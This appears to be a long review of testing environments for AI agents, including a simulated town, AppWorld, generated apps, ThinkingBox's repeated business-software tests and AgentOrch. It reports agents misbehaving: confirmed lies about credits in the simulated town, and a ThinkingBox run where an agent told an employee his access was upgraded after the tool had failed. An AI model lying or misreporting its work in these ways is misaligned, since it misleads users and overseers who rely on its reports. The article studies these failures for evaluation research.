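The town has no agreed standard for a good outcome, whereas in the market everyone can agree that paying $13 is worse than paying $10 for the same suitable meal. For example, GPT-5-mini's agents committed almost no crimes in the town, but they all died. Claude's agents cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour of proposals. Akkil and colleagues call this strong governance, although anything over 85% counts as rubber-stamping on their own scale.

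Even the claim that Claude's town was the most law-abiding depends on the measure. It had no violent crimes, thefts or arson, but it had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to have no credits left when the town's records showed it still had some.

A simulated society may have no best outcome to calculate, but researchers can still check many specific claims against its records. This makes the finding about lies one of the study's firmer results. A language model first searched the logs for deception and flagged 28 cases in the mixed town, but the researchers could confirm only 12. Some of the others were true accusations of theft or arson.

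Researchers can also use the market's best possible outcome to find where a failure occurs. If agents do well with perfect search but badly with ordinary search, researchers know to improve the search stage. They have no equivalent comparison for a failed government in the town.

The town's builders argue that short tests can't reveal changes that take weeks, and the market provides no evidence about those changes. A town can suggest what to test next. Adam Binksmith, whose organisation AI Digest has run a group of agents for more than a year, told Shaastra that the project is less like a controlled experiment than an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study.

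### What becomes harder with more agents

Costs rise with the number of conversations between agents. With 100 customer agents, the market has to run 300 conversations if each contacts three businesses, and 10,000 if each contacts 100. In the rebuilt town, one run with ten agents reached its $10 spending limit after 43 of its 48 simulated hours. The original builders used cheaper models to keep costs down, so their results may not apply to the same companies' best models.

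Small differences early in a run can grow as agents respond to one another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared two rules for handling reported crimes, with five runs of each. Under one rule, a report might fail for lack of proof, while under the other, the town's records always proved a true report.

| Crimes per run | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
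| Proof uncertain | 21 | 68 | 46 | 67 | 65 | 267 |
| Proof certain | 123 | 89 | 13 | 33 | 2 | 260 |

A researcher would conclude from the first pair of runs alone that certain proof increased crime almost sixfold, and from the last pair alone that it nearly eliminated crime. Yet the totals are almost the same. Ten agents in one town affect one another, so they don't count as ten independent observations, and researchers need more runs, not just more agents. Customers in the market shop largely separately, which makes each run more informative.

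Four models can fill ten roles in 286 proportions, or in more than a million combinations (4¹⁰) if it also matters which model has which role. The original experiment tested five combinations. Its one mixed town therefore can't establish how mixed groups behave in general.

A log records which agent threw a punch, but the cause may be an insult from another agent two days earlier or a line in the prompt. The direct way to test whether an agent is the cause is to replace it and run the town again. Testing each of ten agents this way, with five runs per agent and five unchanged runs for comparison, would take 55 runs and cost about $550 at $10 a run. It would still miss any failure that requires two particular agents to meet. Anchor took part in every run of the rebuilt town, so those runs don't show how much crime the other nine agents would have committed without it.

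## From hand-built apps in AppWorld to generated apps in Agent World Model

Magentic Marketplace needs only five actions, but testing an agent that handles someone's email, music and payments requires imitations of whole apps. AppWorld, which Trivedi, Khot and colleagues released in 2024, shows how much work it takes to build these by hand. It imitates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and Venmo, with 457 tools in total. The apps contain messages, purchases and payments from about 100 invented people. They took roughly 60,000 lines of code, and the 750 tasks and their tests took another 40,000.

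AppWorld grades the data in its apps after the agent finishes, so the agent can complete the task in any way that avoids unwanted changes. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a flatmate $20. One test checks that the payment exists, with the right amount and recipient. Other tests check for changes that the task did not call for, so an agent that paid the wrong flatmate before paying the right one would fail.

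In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 49% of AppWorld's normal tasks and 30% of its harder "challenge" tasks. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* that Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open-weight model, solved 82% and 62%. After they trained it further on apps written by another model, it solved 91% and 82%.

Training is the main reason for generating apps. An agent that practises on the same nine apps thousands of times may learn those apps instead of learning how to use unfamiliar ones.

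### How a model writes an app

Agent World Model is a program that has a language model write complete environments, each imitating one app or website. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. It worked in seven stages:

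1. **Setting.** The model describes new apps. A filter rejects those that mainly supply content, such as news sites, because a model can invent believable orders but not a believable newspaper. Another filter removes near-duplicates.
2. **Tasks.** The model writes ten tasks for each app. Each must include all the necessary details and be possible with tools alone, without clicking through pages. The user is already logged in.
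3. **Database.** The model designs the tables that the tasks require.
4. **Data.** It fills the tables so that every task is possible from the start.
5. **Tool descriptions.** It specifies each tool's inputs and outputs.
6. **Code.** It writes a Python program that carries out the tools, which agents reach through MCP.
7. **Checks.** For each task, it writes a function that compares the database before and after the agent's run.

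Writing the tasks first ensures the app contains what those tasks need. The average app has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code, but only 129 records, so an agent has far less to search through than on one of Gaia2's phones.

| Stage | Cost per 100 samples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | $0.43 | not given |
| Tasks | $0.56 | not given |
| Database | $3.59 | 88.3% |
| Data | $13.75 | 88.2% |
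| Tool descriptions | $23.74 | not given |
| Code | $12.81 | 86.8% |
| Checks | $2.21 | not given |
| Total | $57.09 | |

If a sample means one environment, each costs about 57 cents, and the whole collection cost less than $600.

### Faults that a test run misses

The pipeline runs each piece of code as soon as the model writes it. If the code fails, the model receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to five times. A database passes if fewer than 10% of its tables fail, and the finished program must start up and list its tools. If no attempt passes, the pipeline keeps the best one.

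This process catches code that crashes immediately, but not code that runs and does the wrong thing. For example, in the paper's simplified excerpt from a Spotify-like app, one tool is described as returning all playlists the user owns or that others have shared with them, but its code returns only those the user owns.

Wang and colleagues had two models review 100 of the environments. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs made 14% of the tasks impossible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83% and judged 11.5% of the tasks impossible. People who inspected the bugs attributed 44% to unusual inputs the code did not handle, such as missing values. The instructions to GPT-5 probably contributed, since they prohibit error handling and any validation beyond data types.

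Impossible tasks also make the environments look harder than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 solved 36.1%, which the researchers say confirms that the tasks are challenging. Their breakdown by difficulty implies that about 31% of the tasks were solved by neither model. If the reviewers' estimates are right, more than a third of those may have been impossible. The models may have failed others because they had only 20 steps, a tight limit for the hardest group, where runs averaged 18.

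### One music app from description to grade

Spotify is a borderline case under the instructions for the first stage, because a model can imitate playlists, a music library and followed artists, but not the audio or the discovery of new music. The resulting app has 45 tools, about 2,400 lines of code and 25 kinds of record, including albums, podcasts and listening history.

In one task, the user wants the agent to find "Blinding Lights" by The Weeknd and add it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The starting data therefore has to include the song, the artist and a playlist that doesn't yet contain the song. An agent would list the available tools, search for the song, look up the playlist and call a tool that adds the song to the playlist by writing a new row in the database.

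The checking function then compares the playlist's tracks in the databases from before and after the run. It reports whether the agent added "Blinding Lights" and which other tracks it added. GPT-5, as an LLM judge, reads this report along with the record of the agent's steps. Its verdict is "completed" (a reward of 1), "partially completed" (0.1), "agent error" (0) or "environment error" (0).

The function examines only this playlist. If the agent had also deleted a different playlist, the report would be the same, and the judge would have to notice the deletion in the record of steps. AppWorld's tests check the data for such damage.

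Wang and colleagues use a judge because faulty apps can cause a strict check to give the wrong result. In one run, the record showed that the agent had achieved what the user wanted, but a tool error had left the database unchanged, so a check by code alone would have failed the agent. In another, an error led the agent to create a duplicate event and add a session to the wrong event. Every later call appeared to succeed, but the database showed that the right event had not changed.

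To test the judge, the researchers had models grade 100 runs five times each. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times on 83% of the runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 65%. If we count only whether the verdict was "completed" or not, the figures rise to 91% and 82%. This test measures whether the verdicts are consistent, but not whether they are correct. Meta's researchers, by contrast, checked Gaia2's verifier against hand-labelled runs.

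### Three other ways to generate apps

EnvScaler, which Song, Chang and colleagues published in 2026, builds its environments around existing task collections. EnvFactory searches the web for real services to imitate. SynthAPI, built by Szot and colleagues at Apple, starts from eight broad categories such as shopping and finance.

| | Apps | Tools per app, on average | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 9 | 51 | 750 |
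| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 35 | 10,000 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 19 | about 7,000 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 10 | 2,575 |
| SynthAPI | 64 | 164 | 458,752 |

The models that reviewed Agent World Model also reviewed EnvScaler. They found fewer bugs per environment in EnvScaler, but judged that those bugs blocked 57% or 47% of the tasks, depending on the reviewer. A competing team made this comparison, so a neutral one would be useful.

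*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its code more thoroughly. One agent finds documentation, a second writes the app, and a third writes tests for it. The tests check that each tool returns the expected result and changes the data correctly, which could catch the playlist bug, although a model also decides what result to expect.

EnvFactory also rewrites its requests to sound more like what people write, with details left out and things referred to indirectly. In a small experiment with 250 training conversations, the rewriting raised scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard by one point or less. It could still be useful in tests, where overly precise requests remove much of the difficulty.

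SynthAPI has the strictest filter for tasks. For each task, its model writes a verifier and a solution program. The pipeline keeps the task only if the verifier rejects the starting data and accepts the data after the program has run. The first condition excludes tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, a flaw in some of τ-bench's airline tasks. The second shows that a solution exists. However, the program can use record IDs that an agent would have to discover, and the filter can't detect an error if the model misreads the request in the same way when writing both the verifier and the program.

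### More apps or more tasks?

Szot and colleagues used SynthAPI to study what a developer should generate on a fixed budget. They trained 849 models, based on four sizes of Qwen3.5 with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each learned from a different selection of tasks by imitating successful runs of a stronger model, GLM-5.2. The researchers varied four quantities:

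- A, the number of apps, from 8 to 64
- T, the number of tasks per app, from 8 to 1,024
- S, the number of different starting databases for each task (1, 2 or 4)
- D, the number of batches of data in each database (1, 2 or 4), where every batch after the first is there to distract the agent

To compare apps with tasks, they held the total number of tasks fixed, with S at 1 and D at 2. They scored each model on AppWorld and on 100 tasks from four new SynthAPI apps, then rescaled the average so that the untrained model scored 0 and the best observed result was 1.

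For the model with 9 billion parameters, training on 8 apps worked best when there were 64 to 512 tasks in total. With 4,096 tasks or more, 64 apps were clearly best, so 64 tasks in each of 64 apps improved the model more than 512 tasks in each of 8. The smaller sets of apps still had more to practise on, since even 1,024 tasks per app typically used only about half of an app's tools. Extra databases and distracting data also helped mainly when there were more tasks.

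The researchers summarised the results in a formula for the rescaled score:

score = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

Here σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each model size. The first factor sets a ceiling that rises with more apps, databases and distracting data. The second describes how close the model gets to that ceiling as the number of tasks per app grows.

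The researchers compared two ways of spending 32,768 tasks. The first used 32 apps with 1,024 tasks each, one database per task and D = 2. The second used 64 apps with 128 tasks each, four databases per task and D = 4. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the fitted constants give a score of 0.75 for the first mix and 0.83 for the second. The second mix raised that model's success rate on AppWorld's challenge tasks from 53.0% to 56.2%. The gain was larger for the 4-billion model (38.4% to 45.0%) and negligible for the 27-billion model (73.8% to 74.1%).

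The formula was off by 0.03 on average for the most expensive quarter of the training runs, which the researchers had left out when fitting it. A formula based only on the total number of tasks was off by 0.17. This is good evidence that the mix matters within SynthAPI. But half of the score comes from SynthAPI's own apps, and the formula assumes that doubling the apps, the databases or the distracting data has the same effect. A smaller experiment on another dataset, with at most 1,024 tasks, found a similar shift towards more apps.

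The benefit of a new app also depends on how much it differs from existing apps. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that a new environment should change what an agent can do or observe. By their definition, two programs with different code but the same behaviour are the same environment. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions between any two of their 1,000 apps, and almost no overlap in tool names. Yet a random sample of 100 of these apps contains three pet-sitting services, called PawSitter, SitBuddy and WalkLoop. A third pet-sitting app probably teaches an agent less than a new kind of app would.

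### Code or a model behind each tool

A developer can also have a language model invent each tool's reply instead of programming the tool. In C-World, Xi and colleagues do this with a component called the World Engine. For each category of tool, such as email or calendars, they hand-wrote a card describing typical replies and common errors. For each tool call, the model receives the card, the tool's description and a log of the session so far, and generates a plausible response.

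This makes it possible to imitate a tool without programming it, even a tool that does not exist yet. However, a model is less consistent than code. If an agent creates a playlist in a coded app and lists the playlists forty steps later, the app reads the new one from its database. A model has to find it in the log and repeat it accurately. Code has bugs too, but the same bug appears every time, so a developer can find and fix it.

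Wang and colleagues compared their coded apps with GPT-5 as the source of replies, training agents on the same tasks and tools in both cases. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks, including MCP-Universe, which uses real services.

| | Untrained | Trained with GPT-5's replies | Trained with coded apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 53.8 | 52.5 | 65.9 |
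| τ²-bench | 26.4 | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 6.2 | 11.2 |

Agents trained on coded apps did better on all three, and coded apps don't need a model call for every tool reply. But the experiment didn't measure how often GPT-5 contradicted itself, so it can't show that inconsistency caused the gap. Training with model-generated replies can also work well. Szot and colleagues report that SimSAT, a set of training runs with such replies, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on AppWorld's challenge tasks from 26% to 65%. Two older datasets of this kind lowered the same model's score to 16% or less.

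The best evidence for testing agents with invented replies was C-World's rank correlation of 0.883 with live services. That figure matches the live ranking after each agent's first turn, but the correlation with the live ranking by overall score is only 0.60. For nine models, the correlation is 1 − 6D/720, where D here is the sum of the squared differences in rank, which is 14 for the first-turn ranking and 48 for the overall ranking. GPT-5.2, for example, came third with invented replies but seventh on the live services. Differences in scoring may explain part of this, but invented replies alone are not a reliable way to choose between similar models.

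### Running a thousand copies

Each training step in Agent World Model uses 1,024 environments at once. Each environment is a separate program with its own database file, so a playlist that one agent deletes is still there for the others. After each run, the system restores the original file. It prepares the next batch of environments while the model learns from the current one.

Tasks that involve installing software or editing files need stronger isolation, usually a container. *Orchard* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a service from Microsoft Research and two universities that creates and deletes these containers, runs commands in them, moves files and controls network access. The scaffold and the training program run outside this service and send it requests.

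When a container starts, Orchard copies a small program into it to carry out commands, so nobody has to rebuild the hundreds of different containers that a benchmark may use. A central server creates and deletes containers, but commands go straight to the container. In one test, Orchard created 1,000 containers, ran four commands in each and deleted them, all within 26 seconds and without a failure. The cluster described in the paper has 256 virtual processors, far too few for 1,000 containers to run heavy computations at once, so the test mainly measures how well Orchard starts containers and communicates with them.

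Peng and colleagues estimate that running 128 containers for ten days would cost $3,362, compared with $7,078 on two commercial services. Using spare cloud capacity, which the provider can take back at any time, would reduce the cost to $673. On a set of command-line tasks, agents scored one or two points higher in Orchard than in ordinary containers, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

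Keeping the scaffold separate also makes experiments cleaner, because a researcher can change it without changing the environment. On a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, a better scaffold raised one trained model's pass@3 from 59.6% to 73.9% and its pass^3 from 31.7% to 41.0%.

### Why better training does not prove better measurement

Agent World Model, EnvFactory and SynthAPI justify their environments mainly by showing that agents trained in them do better on other benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence for a training tool, but training can work despite faults that would make a test unreliable.

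In Agent World Model's training, the agent attempts each task 16 times, and the method reinforces what the better attempts did. It adjusts the model according to (R − m)/s, where R is an attempt's reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of all 16 rewards. If a bug makes the task impossible and every attempt earns 0, the task is mostly wasted because the rewards don't differ. If the same task were used in a test, every agent would fail it. If 14% of a test's tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 86%.

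The training gains are also uncertain. Xu and colleagues retested the models that Wang and colleagues had trained and released, and found a loss on τ²-bench instead of a gain.

| τ²-bench score | Untrained | Trained in Agent World Model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tested by Wang and colleagues | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, tested by Xu and colleagues | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, tested by Wang and colleagues | 26.4 | 33.5 |
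| Qwen3-8B, tested by Xu and colleagues | 32.3 | 28.4 |

The untrained scores differ by six to nine points, so the two laboratories must have run the benchmark differently, possibly because Wang and colleagues adapted it to the tool interface their agents had used in training. If so, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the interface. Their results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard fit this explanation, since the trained 8-billion-parameter model gained 27 points on the simplest tasks and only one on the hardest.

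SynthAPI's results show how a generated test can mislead. The table compares a 9-billion-parameter model trained on SynthAPI's recommended mix with an untrained model three times its size.

| Success rate | Trained 9B model | Untrained 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| New SynthAPI apps | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| AppWorld, challenge tasks | 56.2% | 61.5% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 75.5% | 80.2% |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, multi-turn | 49.9% | 54.4% |

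The smaller model leads by 43 points on apps from the generator it trained with, but trails by about five points on all three outside benchmarks. Although the four SynthAPI apps were new to it, it had trained on tools, databases and requests of the same style. SynthAPI might rank models more fairly when none of them has trained on apps from its generator, but a developer who trains a model on generated apps should not use apps from the same source to compare it with other models.

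### Who checked the tasks

People did little of the checking. In Agent World Model, people sorted the bugs into types, while models rated whether the tasks were feasible and whether the data and tools supported them. Wang and colleagues recommend human inspection as a future improvement. SynthAPI filters its tasks with code, and Szot and colleagues report no review by people. Xi and colleagues compared two LLM judges with human rankings on 40 C-World requests. The judges' correlations with people were 0.76 and 0.73, close to the 0.77 between people. This supports using the judges to grade answers, but it doesn't test whether the tasks are sound.

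Four people worked on every Gaia2 scenario, which would be impractical for 458,752 tasks. People could instead estimate how many tasks are faulty from a random sample. They would attempt each sampled task with the same tools as the agent, then check whether the verifier's verdict was right. If the fault rate were 14%, a sample of 200 tasks would be enough to estimate it to within about five percentage points.

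## ThinkingBox and repeated tests on simulated business software

Microsoft's ThinkingBox has 507 tasks set in five invented organisations: a shop, a hotel-booking service, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. People inspected every task, whereas hardly anyone has checked the thousands of tasks that generated apps supply. Each model attempted each ThinkingBox task 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results.

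### How ThinkingBox runs and grades a task

The agent receives a request, the company's policies and about 30 tools, which it calls through MCP. It also talks to a simulated user, a small language model that has facts such as the booking number but gives them only when asked.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* explains how the system keeps attempts separate. For each attempt, a program called the session proxy starts new copies of the software behind the tools and loads the task's original records. It passes the agent's calls to these copies, collects the final records through tools the agent can't see, and shuts everything down. As in Agent World Model, many attempts can run at once.

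The grader compares the final database with the one correct version written for the task. As in AppWorld, the agent can take any steps to get there, but a missing, wrong or extra record fails the run. In 30 tasks, an LLM judge also checks the final message, for example to confirm that the agent told a guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed. The grader doesn't check the message in the other 477 tasks, so an agent can pass if it makes the right changes but describes them wrongly.

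Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential cases from real companies but invented all the records. They excluded cases with more than one defensible outcome and don't claim that the rest are typical of office work. The databases are tiny, with 72 to 231 rows per organisation, so the main difficulty is applying the policies rather than finding the data.

### An upgrade that never happened

In one published run, Daniel, an employee of the bank, asks for an upgrade to his access to the Admin Panel.

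1. The agent searches the bank's policy, which treats a change of access level as a new request.
2. Daniel explains that he has read-only access and has just become a team lead, so he should now be able to make changes.
3. The agent looks up his job and his current access. Both match what he said.
4. It calls the tool that grants access, with the correct name and level. The tool returns an error: the employee already has access to this application.
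5. The agent tells Daniel that he qualifies and that it has updated his access.

In the database, Daniel still has read-only access. There are 12 access records instead of 13, and five support tickets instead of six. The agent should have revoked the old access, granted the new level, checked that the change had worked and recorded it in a ticket. Its reply clearly confirmed the change and it had made the right tool call, so a grader that read only the reply or looked only for that call would have missed the failure.

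The error message was true but easy to misread, because Daniel had a different kind of access from the one he wanted. The case is a fair test because real software produces many messages like this.

A failed run can also leave the user satisfied. In another case, a customer asked about the status of a ticket, and the agent found it and described it accurately. The run failed because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold, as the shop's policy requires while the delivery company investigates. This omission is less serious than telling an employee that he has access he lacks, but both runs score zero.

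Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models to see how many looked finished. In 81% of them, the agent had called at least one tool that changes data and closed the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool result also contained no explicit error. In the records, 78% of the failed runs had left a wrong value, 43% had added something unwanted and 25% had left something out.

### Scores over twenty runs

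The updated paper covers 18 models, nine of which are in the table. The table's last column gives the share of each model's failed runs that came from tasks it never passed.

| Model | Success in a single run | Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed | Failures on never-passed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 | 62% |
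| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 102 | 347 | 58 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.3% | 18 | 411 | 78 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 70 | 215 | 222 | 64% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 are nearly tied on single runs, but Opus has nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every repeated run. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single runs but second on repeated success. All the models used a medium reasoning setting or none, usually with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, so some may do better with more reasoning or a higher token limit.

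The paper also reports pass^20, the chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, but its formula gives partial credit for tasks the agent sometimes failed. It raises each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 still adds 0.36 of a task to the total. GPT-5.4 scores 30.6% by this formula, although it passed 128 of the 507 tasks all 20 times, or 25.2%, which is the figure Microsoft published earlier. The paper's 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 appears to be the share of tasks passed all 20 times, so the counts in the table are safer to compare.

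These differences between models don't show up on ordinary programming exercises. Eight of the models also took HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and all scored between 91% and 95%. Their ThinkingBox scores ranged from 19% to 67%.

### Failures that recur and failures that come and go

About 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs came from tasks it failed all 20 times, compared with 14% for Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The two models have nearly the same average score but would need different safeguards.

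Most of Kimi's failures are intermittent. It passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so another attempt would often succeed. But a company would know to retry only if something detected the failure, and the second attempt would have to start from a database that the first may have damaged. ThinkingBox restores the records before each run, which a real insurer can't always do.

Another attempt would help GPT-6 Astra much less. For the tasks that Astra always fails, a company would do better to change the instructions, repair a tool or have people do the work. Most of these tasks are possible, since Kimi passed at least 116 of the 147 that Astra never passed.

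An agent that fails a task in all 20 runs may still be able to do it. If its chance of success were 14% per run, it would fail all 20 about 5% of the time.

The simulated user also varies its wording between runs and sometimes makes unsupported or contradictory claims. Two LLM judges flagged 6.3% of its replies for such claims, though human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they checked. These claims probably explain few of the failures overall, but they may matter more for GPT-5.2, where the judges flagged 24% of the simulated user's replies.

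Li and colleagues attribute 80% of failures to tool use, averaged across models. This category covers any run in which a tool call or search failed and the agent did not recover. They check for this label first, so a run with both a failed search and a misread policy counts as a tool failure. The figure is good evidence that agents recover poorly from errors, but this way of labeling may undercount other causes.

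### How many runs it takes to tell 90% from 99%

Suppose a company will accept an agent that succeeds on a task 99% of the time but not one that succeeds 90% of the time. The company runs the task repeatedly and approves the agent if it fails few enough times. If the runs are independent, the chances of a wrong decision are as follows.

| Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of approving a 90% agent | Chance of rejecting a 99% agent |
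|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 2.3% |

The first row follows from 0.9²⁰ = 12.2% and 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2%. Running more tests without allowing any failures rejects more of the 90% agents, but also more of the 99% agents. Keeping both errors below 5% takes 61 runs.

Twenty runs are therefore enough to distinguish an agent that usually completes a task from one that usually fails, but not to show that an agent can complete it reliably. Claude Opus 5 probably has a true success rate closer to 90% than 99% on some of the 241 tasks it passed every time.

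Estimating only the average across all tasks takes far fewer runs. With one attempt at each of the 507 tasks, an average of 90% has a standard error of at most 1.3 points, which easily separates it from 99%. But the company can't learn from the average which tasks are safe to hand over.

Li and colleagues estimate that the 20 rounds cost $870 for GPT-5.4 and $3,206 for Claude Opus 5, excluding the simulated user. At the same prices, 61 rounds would cost about $2,650 and $9,800. A large company can afford that, but ruling out rarer failures costs much more. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs of the task with no failures.

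### What Princeton's researchers mean by reliability

Repeating a task under the same conditions reveals only one kind of unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton also changed the conditions and asked agents how confident they were. The researchers' overall reliability score is the average of three parts, each between 0 and 1.

**Consistency** is the degree to which an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Each task's results are scored as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because both get the same result every time. Four successes in five runs score 0.36. The consistency score also covers how much the agent's actions and costs vary.

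**Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and data, and injected faults with a probability of 20%. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% when the instructions are reworded scores 0.8 on that test.

**Predictability** depends on how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. A well-calibrated agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. An agent that reports 90% every time but succeeds 70% of the time has a calibration score of 0.8. An agent that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user spot bad runs. The researchers therefore also measured discrimination, the chance that a successful run received a higher confidence rating than a failed one, which would be 0.5 if the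 agent were guessing.

They report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Agents handled injected faults and changed formats well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

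Princeton's *Benchmark*, a public dashboard, listed 15 agents for GAIA as of June 2026. Their accuracy ranged from 12.9% to 79.2%, but their reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.85. The most accurate agent scored 0.79 for calibration but had the lowest discrimination score on the list, 0.57, which means its confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

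The scoring method explains some of the narrow range. The least accurate agent and the most accurate one both scored 0.84 for consistency of results, because one mostly fails and the other mostly succeeds. An agent can also be robust at any level of accuracy. Weak agents therefore start with fairly high reliability scores, which leaves less room for improvement. The four most accurate agents still had the four highest reliability scores. The dashboard supports the claim that high accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability, but it's weaker evidence that reliability hasn't improved.

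ThinkingBox's newer results are more mixed. Single-run success doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, and the number of tasks passed every time more than tripled, from 70 to 241. Single-run success fell by seven points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, but the number of tasks passed every time rose from 128 to 231. GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 82 tasks every time. On this benchmark, repeated success has lately risen faster than single-run success in some models, though not steadily. The two studies' methods also differ, since Princeton reduced the models' randomness where it could, while ThinkingBox left it at the normal level for most models.

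### Copying real services in AgentOrch

ThinkingBox's companies are invented, so there is no original to compare them with. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 650 workflows built on Workato, a real platform that companies use to automate office procedures. The workflows use 64 tools for services such as Slack, Jira, Salesforce and Google Sheets. Varying the inputs and faults yields 3,220 test cases.

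The researchers ran the original workflows on real services through Workato's connectors and recorded each call, reply and final output. They then built a simulated backend with the same tool names, inputs and reply format. Agents run only on the simulation, which the researchers reset for each case.

To check the copy, the researchers replayed the recorded calls in it one at a time and graded the results as if an agent had made the calls. The required inputs matched the originals in 99.97% of cases, the resulting changes matched in 99.32%, and the overall score was 98.54%. This is strong evidence that the copy behaves correctly when an agent makes the same calls as the original workflow.

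The replay didn't cover agents' mistaken calls, such as searching with an invalid filter, updating a record the agent has already deleted or sending a date in the wrong format. The real service might reject such a call, ignore part of it or accept it with an odd result. The researchers built the copy around the operations in the original workflows, so its replies to unexpected calls are the least certain to match the real service's. They could be tested by running a sample of agents' calls on spare accounts with the real services and comparing the replies.

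The copy also leaves out request limits, delays and colleagues who edit the same records. An agent that does well on it may still struggle with the real software when it is busy.

### Planning ahead or acting step by step

Liu and colleagues used the copy to compare two ways of working. In one, the model writes the whole workflow, including branches and loops, before it sees any input, and the workflow then runs without the model. In the other, the model takes one action at a time in a loop like ReAct's.

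They scored both in two ways. The main score gives partial credit for matching the original procedure, including the order of its steps, and for making the right changes. The stricter "final accuracy" counts a case as correct only if all the changes and the final output are correct.

| Model | Main score: planned | Main score: step by step | Final accuracy: planned | Final accuracy: step by step |
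|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.1% | 50.8% | 4.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 28.1% | 50.1% | 10.3% | 29.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.2% | 62.2% | 8.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 63.5% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 Thinking | 59.9% | 68.4% | 32.3% | 55.3% |

Working step by step was more accurate than planning everything in advance for all 31 models in the main comparison. The researchers emphasise the 79% drop in the gap on the main score, from 40.7 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 Thinking. In final accuracy, the gap for the same two models shrank only from 25.7 points to 23. Plans have improved a great deal, but so has working step by step, and a company that needs the whole job done correctly still loses a lot of accuracy by planning everything in advance.

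Most failed plans never ran properly. Across the 31 models, 71% of planned cases produced nothing that the grader could score, compared with 0.5% of step-by-step cases. Models often gave a tool the wrong type of input or referred incorrectly to the result of an earlier step. A step-by-step agent sees the error message and can try again. The untested error replies therefore matter to the comparison, because only step-by-step agents read them during a run.

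Models can repair many of the faulty plans before anyone uses them. Letting models revise their plans after seeing them run raised the main score by about six points on average. For three of the models, automatic checks alone gave most of that gain, without running the plan. Training on 3,000 other workflows raised the score by 12 points on average.

Planning is cheaper, since step-by-step agents called the model 15 to 35 times as often as planning agents and produced 1.4 to 5.3 times as much text. A finished plan also leads to the same choices every time the input is the same, so any mistake in it recurs and a tester can find it in a few runs. A step-by-step agent that fails once in a hundred runs may pass every test and then fail with a customer.

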